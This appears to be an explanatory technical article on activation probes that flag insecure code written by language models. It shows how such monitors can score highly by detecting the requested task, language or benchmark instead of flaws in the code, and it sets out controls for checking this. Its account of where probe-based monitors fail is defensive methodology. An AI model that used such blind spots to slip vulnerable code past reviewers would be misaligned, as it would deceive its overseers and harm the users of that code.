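# Insecurity probes that read the requested task instead of the written code

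## What an insecurity probe is and how it can read the task instead

An insecurity probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that uses a language model's internal state to predict whether a piece of code is vulnerable. The code may be the model's own output or a function someone else wrote that the model is given to read. To build a probe, a researcher runs many code samples labelled vulnerable or secure through the model, records the numbers the model computes along the way, and fits a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

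Researchers turned to these probes largely because asking the model whether code is secure works badly. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, asked five open-weight models for a written verdict on vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, and got the same verdict for both in 72–97% of cases. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, report that prompting the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave 49% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, while a linear probe on the same model gave 79%. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, go further and conclude that models are "often aware" of vulnerabilities as they write them.

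Some coding tasks lead to vulnerable code far more often than others, so an insecurity probe can score well by recognising the task and ignoring the code the model wrote. A good score therefore does not show that the probe detects vulnerabilities in the code.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words and, in code, also brackets and operators. It turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to it:

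h(new) = h(old) + attention + MLP

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at a single position. The vector h at one token and one layer is called an activation or hidden state.

In the models discussed here, attention runs only backwards, so an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. An activation at the last token of the prompt therefore cannot depend on the code, which has not been written yet. But an activation partway through the code can carry information about the prompt, which is one way a probe meant to read the code can pick up the task instead.

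A linear probe computes a single number from an activation:

score = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit the probe, converts the score to a probability p between 0 and 1. It picks w and b to minimise the average of −log p over the vulnerable samples plus the average of −log(1 − p) over the secure ones. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, use this loss on an image-recognition network and show how easily a probe can fit its training data when the vectors are long and the samples few. With 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept, logistic regression separated the training data perfectly for all 148 concepts they tried. Success on the training samples is therefore almost meaningless, so researchers score probes on samples they held back, and the scores depend heavily on which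 samples those are.

The usual summary of a probe's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable sample scores above a randomly chosen secure one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Take five samples, with invented scores:

| Sample | Task | Code | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
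| A | look up a user | vulnerable | 0.9 |
| B | look up a user | secure | 0.6 |
| C | look up a user | vulnerable | 0.4 |
| D | sort a list | secure | 0.3 |
| E | sort a list | secure | 0.1 |

Pairing each of the two vulnerable samples with each of the three secure ones gives six pairs. A scores above B, D and E. C scores above D and E but below B. The vulnerable sample scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Most people would call that a decent probe, but the calculation does not use the task column.

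### One task, two programs

Security researchers sort software flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of weakness types. A CWE is a kind of flaw and should not be confused with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which is one disclosed vulnerability in one product. CWE-89, for instance, is SQL injection, where SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose that someone asks a model for a Python function that finds a user by name. The model might write this:

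```python
def find_user(cursor, name):
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
    return cursor.fetchone()
```

Or it might write this:

```python
def find_user(cursor, name):
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
    return cursor.fetchone()
```

The first version inserts the name into the query by string concatenation. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` as a name makes the condition true for every row, and the function returns a user whose name the visitor never knew. The second version uses a parameterised query, which sends the name separately so that the database treats it as plain data whatever it contains. Both versions satisfy the request and work for ordinary names. The few tokens that differ between them make the first version an instance of CWE-89.

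A scenario is a coding task as someone requests it, however the request is worded. Benchmarks of secure code generation consist of scenarios. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) lists several by weakness type. Reading a requested file from a safe folder and unpacking a tar archive come under path traversal (CWE-22), and removing trailing whitespace from strings comes under out-of-bounds write (CWE-787).

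### How the task gets into the score

Reading the task can help a probe predict the label only if the label varies with the task. Early evidence on generated code consists mostly of averages. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) tested the coding assistant GitHub Copilot on 89 scenarios, and about 40% of the roughly 1,700 resulting programs were vulnerable, according to a commentary in Communications of the ACM. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) breaks the vulnerability rate down by kind of requirement, from 52% where security and functionality conflicted to 66% where the requirements were ambiguous. These categories are not coding tasks, so the comparison only suggests that the rate also varies by task.

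Programming language makes a larger difference. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, found that the code model CodeLlama (70B) wrote code that was both working and secure for 10% of C prompts and 40% of Python prompts. A probe for that combined label could get some of its predictive power just by telling C from Python, without using the code's logic.

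The task can also predict flaws that its designers did not intend. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), which compares seven models, the most common weakness was CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information), and it appeared in code from prompts meant to elicit CWE-502 (unsafe deserialisation). Sorting samples by the intended weakness would therefore miss part of the link between request and label.

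Activations also have to carry the task in a form that a linear probe can use, and there is fairly strong evidence that they do. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) ran two kinds of probe on the same code-model activations, using C functions from real security fixes. Probes that distinguished weakness types among vulnerable samples reached a median AUROC of 0.877, while those that distinguished vulnerable from secure code peaked at 0.648. The pattern held across eight models.

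The comparison is not entirely fair, because a vulnerable function and its repaired version differ by a small patch, while a buffer overflow and an SQL injection tend to occur in quite different programs. But the same imbalance affects an ordinary insecurity probe, since its training data usually mixes very different tasks. Weakness type is also only a stand-in for the task, and the models in this experiment were given finished code without the request. Including the request in the prompt should, if anything, make the task easier to read, but this is an inference that Melo and colleagues did not test.

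Logistic regression can lower its loss with any direction that separates the labels, whether or not that direction represents a security flaw. If the labels follow the tasks, a direction that separates the tasks is enough. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed how far this can go. They trained a probe to detect, say, horses, collected the horse-free images that it mistook for horses, and trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. On real test images, probes trained this way still averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for normal probes and 50% for guessing. Most of what looked like horse detection could be achieved using whatever tends to appear alongside horses.

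Probes on language models have the same weakness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones and got above 98% accuracy on data similar to the training data. They then replaced the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes had learned the phrasing, so they classified only 8–37% of the rewritten prompts correctly and called the rest malicious. The study covered requests for harmful content rather than code, but a coding task is at least as easy to detect as a turn of phrase, and I see nothing in how probes are fitted that would make them ignore it.

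The five samples above show how this affects the AUROC. The probe orders five of the six pairs correctly, for an overall AUROC of 0.83, but four of those five compare a user lookup with a sorting function. Only two pairs compare lookups with each other, A against B and C against B, and the probe gets one right and one wrong. Its AUROC is therefore 0.5 within the only task where the code could be either secure or insecure. Two pairs prove nothing about a real probe, but the same gap can appear in a dataset of any size.

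### What a high score can mean

A high score may reflect the topic of the request. If the activation encodes that the task involves a database, and most database examples in the training set were vulnerable, the probe can learn to detect database tasks instead of vulnerabilities. Such a probe would give both versions of `find_user` about the same score.

The probe's score may instead reflect the model's propensity, or its tendency to write vulnerable code for this particular request. Propensity can change while the topic stays the same. Sternfeld and colleagues changed a single character in a prompt about unpacking a tar archive, turning "otherwise," into "otherwiseV", and the code model DeepSeek-Coder (33B) dropped the check that keeps unpacked files inside the destination folder. They also trained probes at the last prompt token, separately for each model, language and weakness, on prompts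 that differed by similarly small edits. The mean AUC was about 0.70. Topic can hardly explain that result, since it barely varied within each probe's data, and the probes could not have been reading the code, which had not been written yet. Propensity is the natural explanation, though the label required code to work as well as be secure, so some of the signal may concern ordinary bugs. Such a probe is useful as an early warning, but its forecast is about the request, so two programs sampled from the same prompt get the same forecast even if only one of them concatenates.

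The score may instead reflect a property of the code the model wrote, in which case the probe separates the two versions of `find_user` even when the request is identical. Only this result supports the claim that a model represents its own code as insecure, and Wendlinger and colleagues' description of models as "often aware" depends on it. They obtain their security direction by subtracting the average activation on insecure samples from the average on secure ones, and they acknowledge that such hand-built contrasts can bring in unwanted concepts. Even a probe that separates the two versions might be detecting a plus sign next to a `SELECT` string. That is a shallow property of the code, and calling it awareness would require further argument.

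A probe that reads the task can score well on a benchmark and still fail in use. It flags every SQL task, even when the code uses safe parameterised queries, so developers soon learn to ignore it. It also misses insecure code written for tasks that look routine. Suppose a model writes a date-formatting helper that passes user input to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Date-formatting code was nearly always secure in the training data, so the probe gives the helper a low score, and a reviewer who relies on the probe never opens the file.

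The problem is worse with steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes in order to change the output. In one method, Yu and colleagues take the direction perpendicular to the probe's decision boundary and add it to the hidden state whenever the probe signals a risk. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this raised the share of secure programs from 76.8% to 84.3%, as judged by the code analyser CodeQL. They fitted a separate probe for each weakness type on balanced pairs of vulnerable and secure code, which gives some protection against finding a direction that only separates tasks. A probe fitted on an unsorted mix of tasks lacks this protection, so its direction may point from database work towards other work, and adding it would then push the model away from the requested task.

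The result could be mistaken for success, because an analyser finds no SQL injection in a program that contains no query. Sternfeld and colleagues similarly criticise benchmarks that check only security, because they count code as secure even if it never implements the requested function. Yu and colleagues measured whether steered models still write working code, but they used HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, so that check might not detect a model that had stopped doing the database task.

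Telling these explanations apart takes several tests:

- Score a scenario-only baseline, a predictor that knows which task someone requested and nothing about the code, and see how much the probe adds to it.
- Train the same probe on the activation at the last prompt token, where there is no code to read.
- Read the activations over the written code and check whether the score rises above the prompt-end result.
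- Put every sample of a scenario entirely in training or entirely in test, so that the probe cannot profit from tasks it has already seen.
- Compare vulnerable and secure code written for the same scenario.
- Remove the task information from the prompt or the activation, or swap in another task's, and see whether the score survives.

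## Measuring how well the task alone predicts insecurity, and balancing the data

The scenario-only baseline needs no activations, so a researcher can compute it before training a probe. The researcher first calculates each scenario's vulnerability rate, which is the share of its samples that are vulnerable, then gives every sample its scenario's rate as a score and computes the AUROC of those scores.

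### A worked example

Suppose that a model writes 100 programs for each of four scenarios. The tasks and numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Vulnerable | Secure | Rate, used as the score | Vulnerable–secure pairs within the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| save an uploaded file | 90 | 10 | 0.9 | 900 |
| unpack an archive | 70 | 30 | 0.7 | 2,100 |
| look up a user | 30 | 70 | 0.3 | 2,100 |
| format a date | 10 | 90 | 0.1 | 900 |
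| Total | 200 | 200 | | 6,000 |

The 200 vulnerable and 200 secure samples make 40,000 pairs. The 90 vulnerable upload programs outscore all 190 secure programs from the other three scenarios, which gives 17,100 correctly ordered pairs. The vulnerable archive programs add 70 × 160 = 11,200 and the vulnerable lookup programs add 30 × 90 = 2,700, for a total of 31,000. In another 6,000 pairs, both programs come from the same scenario and tie, which AUROC counts as half. The baseline's AUROC is therefore (31,000 + 3,000) / 40,000 = 0.85. Calling every upload and archive program vulnerable and everything else secure gets 320 of the 400 right, an accuracy of 0.80. A probe with these figures would look useful, even though the baseline reaches them without using the code.

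AUROC is an average over pairs, so it splits exactly according to where the pairs come from. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, write the split as

AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · AUROCᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (Vᵢ · Sⱼ) / (V · S)

Here AUROCᵢⱼ is the probability that a vulnerable sample from scenario i scores higher than a secure one from scenario j. Vᵢ is the number of vulnerable samples in scenario i, Sⱼ is the number of secure samples in scenario j, and V and S are the totals. Sudjianto and Liu were thinking of credit scoring and fraud detection, where a good overall AUROC can hide a group of customers that the model ranks no better than chance. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) uses the same identity for two groups of patients. The identity holds for any grouping, so it also applies to coding tasks.

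In the example, pairs from the same scenario make up 6,000 of 40,000, or 15%, and the baseline can only tie on them. It gets 31,000 of the other 34,000 right, or 0.912. So

AUROC = 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.912 = 0.85

Suppose a probe ranks the scenarios in the same way but also detects vulnerable code perfectly within each one. Its AUROC is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.912 = 0.925. This is only 0.075 higher than a score that ignores the code, and a reader comparing two probes could easily attribute that difference to a better layer or a luckier seed.

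More scenarios make this worse. With K scenarios of equal size, the share of pairs that fall within a scenario is (1 − R) / K, where R is the share of the label's variance that the scenario explains. To calculate R, divide the variance of the scenarios' vulnerability rates by p(1 − p), where p is the overall vulnerability rate. In the example, R = 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4 and K = 4, which gives the same 15%. With 100 scenarios and the same R, only 0.6% of the pairs compare two programs written for the same task, so the overall AUROC depends almost entirely on comparisons between tasks.

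On any given test set, no score that depends only on the scenario can beat the scenario rates of that same test set. A probe that clearly exceeds this baseline must therefore be using something else, although that could still be the wording of the prompt. A probe can also score below the baseline and be a much better vulnerability detector. For example, a probe that ignored the task and ordered 80% of all pairs correctly, both within and between scenarios, would score only 0.80. When the baseline is high, the overall AUROC therefore can't show how well a probe detects vulnerabilities, and its AUROC within scenarios has to be estimated separately.

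### Computing the baseline on held-out data

The example used each sample's own label in working out its scenario's rate. With 100 samples per scenario this hardly matters, but with a few it matters a great deal. Take labels that are pure coin flips, with two samples per scenario. Some scenarios will come out all vulnerable and some all secure by luck, and the baseline will score about 0.875 on data where the task predicts nothing. With one sample per scenario it will score a perfect 1. The remedy is to compute the rates on training samples and score the test samples with them:

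```python
rate = train.groupby("scenario")["vulnerable"].mean()
score = test["scenario"].map(rate)
baseline = roc_auc_score(test["vulnerable"], score)
```

Looking up a scenario's rate of vulnerable code works only if that scenario also appears in training. A scenario-level split keeps test scenarios out of training, which is one reason to add baselines that use the prompt's text. The simplest is a bag of words, which counts how often each word occurs in the prompt, ignoring order, and feeds the counts to a logistic regression. If "upload" mostly accompanies vulnerable code in training, a new prompt containing "upload" gets a high score. Another baseline replaces the word counts with a sentence embedding, a vector that a separate language model computes for the whole prompt. Similar requests get similar vectors, so this baseline can connect "save the attachment" with "store an uploaded file"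 even though they share no words.

Both baselines should be given everything the probed model received before it began writing, including the system prompt, file names and any function signature, but none of the code it wrote. They should also use the same split as the probe. A text baseline can pick up differences that the scenario name leaves out, such as the requested programming language, but it will miss finer ones. For example, Sternfeld and colleagues' one-character edit made a model drop a safety check, but it would barely change a sentence embedding. A probe may therefore beat the text baseline by detecting such an effect of the prompt, without using any information from the code.

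### How strongly tasks predict flaws in practice

The constructed example is fairly mild compared with real data. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) collected about 64,000 programs that 12 models wrote for 899 tasks, and ran functional and security tests on them. Among programs that worked, the identity of the task explained 57% of the variance in whether the program was insecure, while the identity of the model explained 6%. If that 57% is the same quantity as R, the corresponding figure in the example is 40%, and with 899 tasks of equal size only about one vulnerable–secure pair in 2,000 would have both programs from the same task. Predicting insecurity from only the type of weakness a task exercises, which is much less specific than the task itself, gave an AUROC of 0.77.

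Rahman and colleagues also measured how often models repeat insecure results. They drew three samples from each model for each task at each temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is), so a program had at most two siblings from the same model, task and temperature. Of 14,495 insecure working programs, 86% had only insecure siblings. With so few samples, this doesn't show that those tasks would stay insecure over a hundred samples. But if the four invented scenarios were sampled three at a time, only about 55% of the vulnerable programs would have two vulnerable siblings, so real models seem to repeat themselves more than the example assumes.

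*SPLASH* gives the overall strength of the link, and *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) shows it task by task. In this benchmark, models write complete web backends for 28 scenarios in 14 frameworks, and the backends are tested with attacks written by security experts. The paper lists how often working programs from 11 models had each weakness in each scenario. In Logger, the share of working programs open to log injection (CWE-117) rounds to 100%. Cross-site scripting (CWE-79), which lets an attacker plant a script in a page that other people view, affected 99% of working programs in ProfileCollection and 66% in Forum. Path traversal affected 84% in RegexSearch, 22% in FileSearch and none in ZipToTxt.

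SQL injection was rare in these results, although it is the standard example of an insecure task. Its rate was 21% in Forum and at most 3% in every other scenario where it was possible. Researchers therefore have to measure the rates on the model and prompts they are studying, since assuming that database tasks are the risky ones would have been wrong here, at least for these models.

The published rates also allow a rough check on a common safeguard, training one probe per weakness type. If each scenario contributed the same number of working programs, scoring programs by their scenario's path-traversal rate would give an AUROC of about 0.91 over the ten scenarios where that flaw was possible. The same calculation for cross-site scripting gives about 0.69 over seven scenarios. The numbers of working programs certainly differ, since some scenarios are much harder to get working than others.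 But the path-traversal AUROC is far enough above 0.5 that the task evidently still predicts insecurity within a single weakness type.

Other facts about a request can be just as informative. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that, in the baseline condition, a scanner found vulnerabilities in about 1% of the C code, 6–10% of the Java and 37–41% of the Python written by three models. The counts for the Qwen model imply an AUROC of 0.80 for a predictor that uses only the requested language. C did worse than Python in Sternfeld and colleagues' results, but their label also required the code to work, and their tasks and models were different, so both findings can be right. A probe trained on either dataset would still learn to associate a language with insecurity, Python in the first and C in the second.

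Pooling benchmarks gives a probe another cue, because each benchmark has its own style of prompt, which the probe can presumably recognise. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), DeepSeekV2-16B wrote vulnerable code in 9.8% of cases on SecCodePLT and 42.1% on SecurityEval. In an equal mixture of the two, a probe that recognised only the benchmark would predict vulnerable code with an AUROC of 0.71.

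| What the predictor knows | Data | AUROC | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness type of the task | Rahman and colleagues, 899 tasks | 0.77 | reported |
| Requested language | *The Language of Security*, Qwen | 0.80 | calculated from counts |
| Source benchmark | *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, DeepSeekV2-16B | 0.71 | calculated, assuming equal numbers |
| Scenario, path traversal only | Vero and colleagues, 10 scenarios | 0.91 | calculated, assuming equal numbers |
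| Scenario, cross-site scripting only | Vero and colleagues, 7 scenarios | 0.69 | calculated, assuming equal numbers |

The four calculated figures use the samples' own labels, which inflates them, but the effect should be small because the groups are large.

There is also evidence that the link holds for new kinds of program. Kordonsky, Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, had six models write 1,050 web applications and recorded which backend flaws tended to accompany which user-visible features. They then used those features and the model's name to predict the flaws in further applications. Even when they left a whole type of application out of the data used to make the predictions, at least one prediction was correct for 43–94% of programs, depending on the model, the application type and the scanner. In the best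 case, the predictions also covered 93% of the flaws present.

Requiring only one correct guess among several is a lenient standard, and a list of the most common flaws might also score quite well. Kordonsky and colleagues identified the features by parsing the generated programs, so their result strictly concerns what a program does rather than what someone requested. The two are close in a web application, though, because the request specifies the features. The study is good evidence that a probe could apply task associations to scenarios it has never seen.

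Kordonsky and colleagues' results on rewording point somewhat the other way. When they rephrased a task without changing its meaning, on average only 12–36% of the flaws found for that task appeared under more than one wording. This is hard to compare with the 86% in *SPLASH*, because they tracked particular flaws in particular features of large programs, while Rahman and colleagues checked only whether a program failed any security test. But it suggests that the exact wording affects which flaws a model writes, which matters when choosing what to balance.

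### Balancing the data

If each scenario has the same proportion of vulnerable samples, the task no longer predicts the label. To achieve this, researchers usually sample many programs from each prompt, drop the scenarios that produced only secure or only vulnerable programs, and discard samples from the larger class in each remaining scenario until the two classes are equal.

In the four-scenario example, the upload scenario has only 10 secure programs, so balancing keeps those and 10 of the 90 vulnerable ones. It keeps 30 of each kind in the archive and lookup scenarios and 10 of each in the date scenario, which leaves 160 of the 400 samples. Every scenario now has a rate of 0.5, so the baseline gives every sample the same score and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

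No other score based on the scenario alone can do better on the balanced set. For example, a probe that always scores uploads above lookups ranks a pair correctly when the upload is vulnerable and the lookup is secure, and incorrectly when the lookup is vulnerable and the upload is secure. There are 10 × 30 = 300 pairs of each kind, so the correct and incorrect rankings cancel. This holds whenever every scenario has the same ratio of vulnerable to secure samples, so a dataset with 20% vulnerable samples in each scenario would work equally well.

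The training set and the test set both need to be balanced, so that learning the task neither helps the probe fit the training data nor raises its test score. A probe trained on unbalanced data and tested on balanced data may look worse than it should, because the part of its score that comes from the task adds noise, which can hide a real signal from the code. Some of this noise remains even when both sets are balanced. In the example, 2,000 of the 6,400 remaining pairs (31%, up from 15%) now fall within a scenario, but the other 69% still compare programs for different tasks.

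Samples can be weighted instead of discarded, so that the vulnerable and secure samples of each scenario carry equal total weight. This also brings the baseline to 0.5, and it keeps all 400 programs. However, each of the ten secure upload programs then counts nine times as much as a vulnerable one, so a wrong label on any of them has nine times the effect.

Vulnerable and secure samples should be balanced within the narrowest unit that the number of samples allows. In Vero and colleagues' results, path traversal affected 15% of relevant working programs in the Go framework Fiber and 79% in the Rust framework Actix. If a scenario includes prompts for both, balancing the classes only across the whole scenario can leave most of the vulnerable samples in Rust and most of the secure ones in Go. The probe can then succeed just by telling the two languages apart. Different wordings of a prompt can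 cause the same problem. The best unit is the exact prompt, because vulnerable and secure samples then differ only in what the model happened to write.

### What balancing costs

Finding both secure and insecure programs for one prompt takes a lot of sampling. If a prompt's vulnerability rate is r, the chance that n samples include at least one of each is 1 − rⁿ − (1 − r)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.9, this is 47% for six samples and 88% for twenty. One of each is also of little use for training, and a researcher has to draw 200 samples to expect ten secure programs from a prompt with a rate of 0.95.

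In *SPLASH*, each open-weight model wrote only six programs per task, and depending on the model, 68 to 153 of the 899 tasks produced both a secure and an insecure working program. Keeping only those tasks would remove more than four fifths of the data set for any one of these models. Data from newer models may be even harder to balance. Rahman and colleagues found that only 6% of the working programs from Claude Opus 5 and 8% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol were insecure, on a smaller set of 80 tasks.

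The scenarios that survive are also unusual, because they are the ones where the model writes the flaw only some of the time. Logger, where essentially every program had the flaw, would contribute nothing to a balanced set for log injection. Since most insecure programs in *SPLASH* had only insecure siblings, balancing would remove much of the insecure code that a developer would meet. A balanced set is the right test of whether a probe reads the code, but it gives a poor estimate of how many flaws the probe would catch in use or how many false alarms it would raise. A researcher needs a second test set, with flaws at their natural rates, to estimate those.

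### Prompts that ask for insecure code

Asking the model for the missing kind of code can balance a one-sided scenario, but it puts the label in the prompt. A researcher who has too few vulnerable lookups might prompt the model with a few unsafe queries as examples, or have it complete a function called `find_user_insecure`. The secure samples might come from a prompt that mentions parameterised queries. Each task then has equal numbers of secure and vulnerable samples, and the scenario-only baseline scores 0.5, but a probe can still learn to detect the request for insecure code, even from activations at the code tokens.

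Instructions to be careful have the same effect. Vero and colleagues ran their scenarios with no security reminder, with a general reminder to follow best practice, and with specific instructions on which weaknesses to avoid. In the Wiki scenario, the rate of cross-site scripting was 82%, 45% and 10% respectively. An equal mix of programs from the first and last conditions would be nearly balanced, with 46% vulnerable and 54% secure. A predictor using only the prompt type would still reach an AUROC of 0.86 on this mix, even though every program came from the same scenario.

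If a prompt's instructions predict whether the code is insecure, a text baseline will detect this, provided that the researcher gives it the instructions as well as the task description. Balancing secure and insecure samples within each exact prompt prevents the problem. If the model never writes a secure version without an instruction to do so, the researcher has to drop the scenario.

### Labels that are wrong for some tasks

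Balancing equalises the labels, which are sometimes wrong. Many datasets take their labels from static analysers, programs that search code for risky patterns without running it. Vero and colleagues cite studies in which detection rates varied greatly between weakness types, languages and frameworks, and analysers missed some classes of flaw entirely. Analysers are good at finding a dangerous call such as `eval` but poor at finding a missing check.

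Labelling errors can make the task appear to predict insecurity when it does not. Suppose that half the programs in each of two scenarios are vulnerable. An analyser finds 90% of the flaws in the first scenario, which involve string concatenation, and 10% of those in the second, which are missing permission checks. It raises no false alarms. The measured rates of vulnerability are then 0.45 and 0.05, and the scenario-only baseline has an AUROC of 0.77 instead of the true 0.5. Balancing on these labels brings the baseline back to 0.5 but does not correct the labels in the second scenario, where 45 of every 95 programs labelled secure are vulnerable. A probe that detected missing permission checks perfectly would score poorly against those labels.

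The invented detection rates are plausible. When Rahman and colleagues ran four analysers on programs with known test results, the tools reported a matching weakness in 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones. Labels from those tools would have been only weakly related to security on that set of tasks.

Running tests is better, but it can also go wrong for some tasks. Some security tests in *SPLASH* enforce a requirement that the prompt never states, so a program can fail them even if a reader of the prompt would see no mistake in it. This was true of 98% of the tasks for CWE-770, a weakness in which a program allocates resources without a limit. When Rahman and colleagues asked a model directly whether the programs for these tasks were vulnerable, its answers ranked them far worse than chance across tasks, with an AUROC of 0.16.

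*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) found similar problems in *BaxBench*. The ProfileCollection scenario's specification is unclear about whether one field should be sent as text or as a file, so two sets of functional tests disagreed substantially. This affects the vulnerability rate because Vero and colleagues count only programs that pass the functional tests. *AutoBaxBuilder* also reports a command injection in the FileSearch scenario, which the original benchmark does not list for that scenario, so some programs that passed every attack may have been vulnerable. A simple precaution is to sort the scenarios by vulnerability rate and read a few programs from each end, since a faulty test tends to push a whole scenario's rate towards 0 or 1.

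### Baselines below chance

Balanced datasets are often small, which makes leave-one-out cross-validation attractive. The researcher holds out one sample, fits on the rest, scores the held-out sample, and repeats this for every sample. On balanced data, this procedure can produce an AUROC far below 0.5.

The balanced upload scenario has 10 vulnerable and 10 secure programs. Holding out a vulnerable program leaves 9 vulnerable programs among 19, a rate of 0.474, while holding out a secure one leaves 10 among 19, a rate of 0.526. The same happens in the other scenarios, so every vulnerable program gets a score below 0.5 and every secure program gets one above it. The scenario-only baseline is therefore exactly 0 when it should be 0.5. A researcher who did not notice this could report that the probe beats the baseline by a very large margin.

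*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) describes the general problem. Removing a sample shifts the average label of the training data away from that sample's label, so a model that leans towards the average will lean away from the right answer. Logistic regression with leave-one-out averaged an AUROC of 0.23 on random data, where it should be 0.5. Most insecurity probes are logistic regressions, so the bias can affect the probe as well as the baseline, and it could make a weak but real signal look worse than guessing.

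Holding out one sample changes the average label of the training data. Austin and colleagues correct this by also removing one randomly chosen training sample of the opposite label, which keeps the average the same in every round. For the scenario-only baseline, the extra sample has to come from the same scenario as the held-out one. Holding out one vulnerable and one secure program from the same scenario also works, as does holding out whole balanced scenarios, because the remaining data are still half vulnerable.

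## Reading the activation at the end of the prompt

The scenario-only baseline shows how well someone could predict insecurity from the task alone. In a second control, the researcher trains the probe on the model's activation at the last token of the prompt, which the model computes before it writes any code.

### Why this activation cannot depend on the code

Attention runs only backwards, as explained earlier, and its formula shows why this keeps the code out of the prompt-end activation at every layer. The model computes three vectors for each token from its current activation: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then adds up the values of the tokens it can attend to:

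attention(t) = Σ a(t, s) · v(s), summed over positions s ≤ t

The weights a(t, s) add up to 1, and a weight is larger when the query at position t matches the key at position s. The sum stops at t because causal attention gives every later token a weight of zero.

Before the first layer, the vector at position t depends only on token t. Each layer then adds an attention term, which uses positions up to t, and an MLP term, which uses position t alone. If the vectors going into a layer depend only on tokens up to their own position, so do the vectors coming out.

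A researcher can run the prompt and the finished code through the model together and still get a valid activation from the end of the prompt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on a model that runs tokens through the same layers several times. In 24 checks, activations from one pass over a whole answer exactly matched those from a separate pass over the shortened text.

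### The best score a prompt-end probe can get

When a model writes many programs for one prompt, they all share the same prompt-end activation, so any probe on it, linear or not, gives them the same score. Every pair of a vulnerable and a secure program ties, so the AUROC within a prompt is exactly 0.5.

All samples of one prompt should get the same score at the end of the prompt, so researchers can use this to check their probing code. If the scores differ, the most likely mistake is an off-by-one index that reads the activation from the first token the model wrote. Tiny rounding differences between runs can also make the scores differ, so it is safer to compute each prompt's score once and reuse it.

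Across prompts, a prompt-end probe can do much better than 0.5. Take two prompts, i and j, with true vulnerability rates rᵢ and rⱼ and n programs each. On average, n²·rᵢ(1 − rⱼ) pairs have a vulnerable program from i and a secure one from j, and n²·rⱼ(1 − rᵢ) pairs have the reverse. The probe has to place all of one prompt's programs above all of the other's. Placing i on top orders the first group of pairs correctly and the second group wrongly, and the difference between the two, per n² pairs, is

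rᵢ(1 − rⱼ) − rⱼ(1 − rᵢ) = rᵢ − rⱼ

So the prompt with the higher rate should go on top. Ranking all prompts by their true vulnerability rate does this for every pair of prompts at once, and no prompt-end probe can beat that ranking on average. With equally many programs per prompt, its AUROC is

best AUROC = 1/2 + D / (4p(1 − p))

where p is the overall vulnerability rate and D is the average absolute difference between the rates of two prompts drawn at random, with the same prompt allowed twice.

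The four invented scenarios from the previous section show what the formula adds. Suppose that each scenario has two wordings, with half the programs coming from each:

| Scenario | Rate, first wording | Rate, second wording | Scenario's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| save an uploaded file | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| unpack an archive | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| look up a user | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| format a date | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

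The scenario rates have not changed, so the scenario-only baseline is still 0.85. For the eight prompts, D is 0.40 and p is 0.5, so the best prompt-end AUROC is 0.90. A probe that scored 0.88 would beat the baseline without any information from the code.

Within the user-lookup scenario, D is 0.2 and p is 0.3, so a prompt-end probe could reach an AUROC of 0.74. An AUROC above 0.5 within a scenario therefore does not show that a probe detects flaws in the code. The researcher has to compare code samples written for the same prompt or show that the prompt's wording does not matter.

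The ceiling also depends on temperature. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, so each prompt yields one program and the prompt's rate is either 0 or 1. D then equals 2p(1 − p) and the best AUROC is 1. At higher temperatures the label is partly random. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that when answers are sampled randomly, no classifier that sees only the question can always predict whether the answer will be correct.

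### Using the prompt-end probe as a control

To use the prompt-end probe as a control, a researcher trains it on the same samples, labels and split as the code-token probe, with the same search over layers. If the code-token probe's pooled AUROC is no higher than the control's, that score gives no reason to think that the probe uses the code, even if the score is as high as 0.85.

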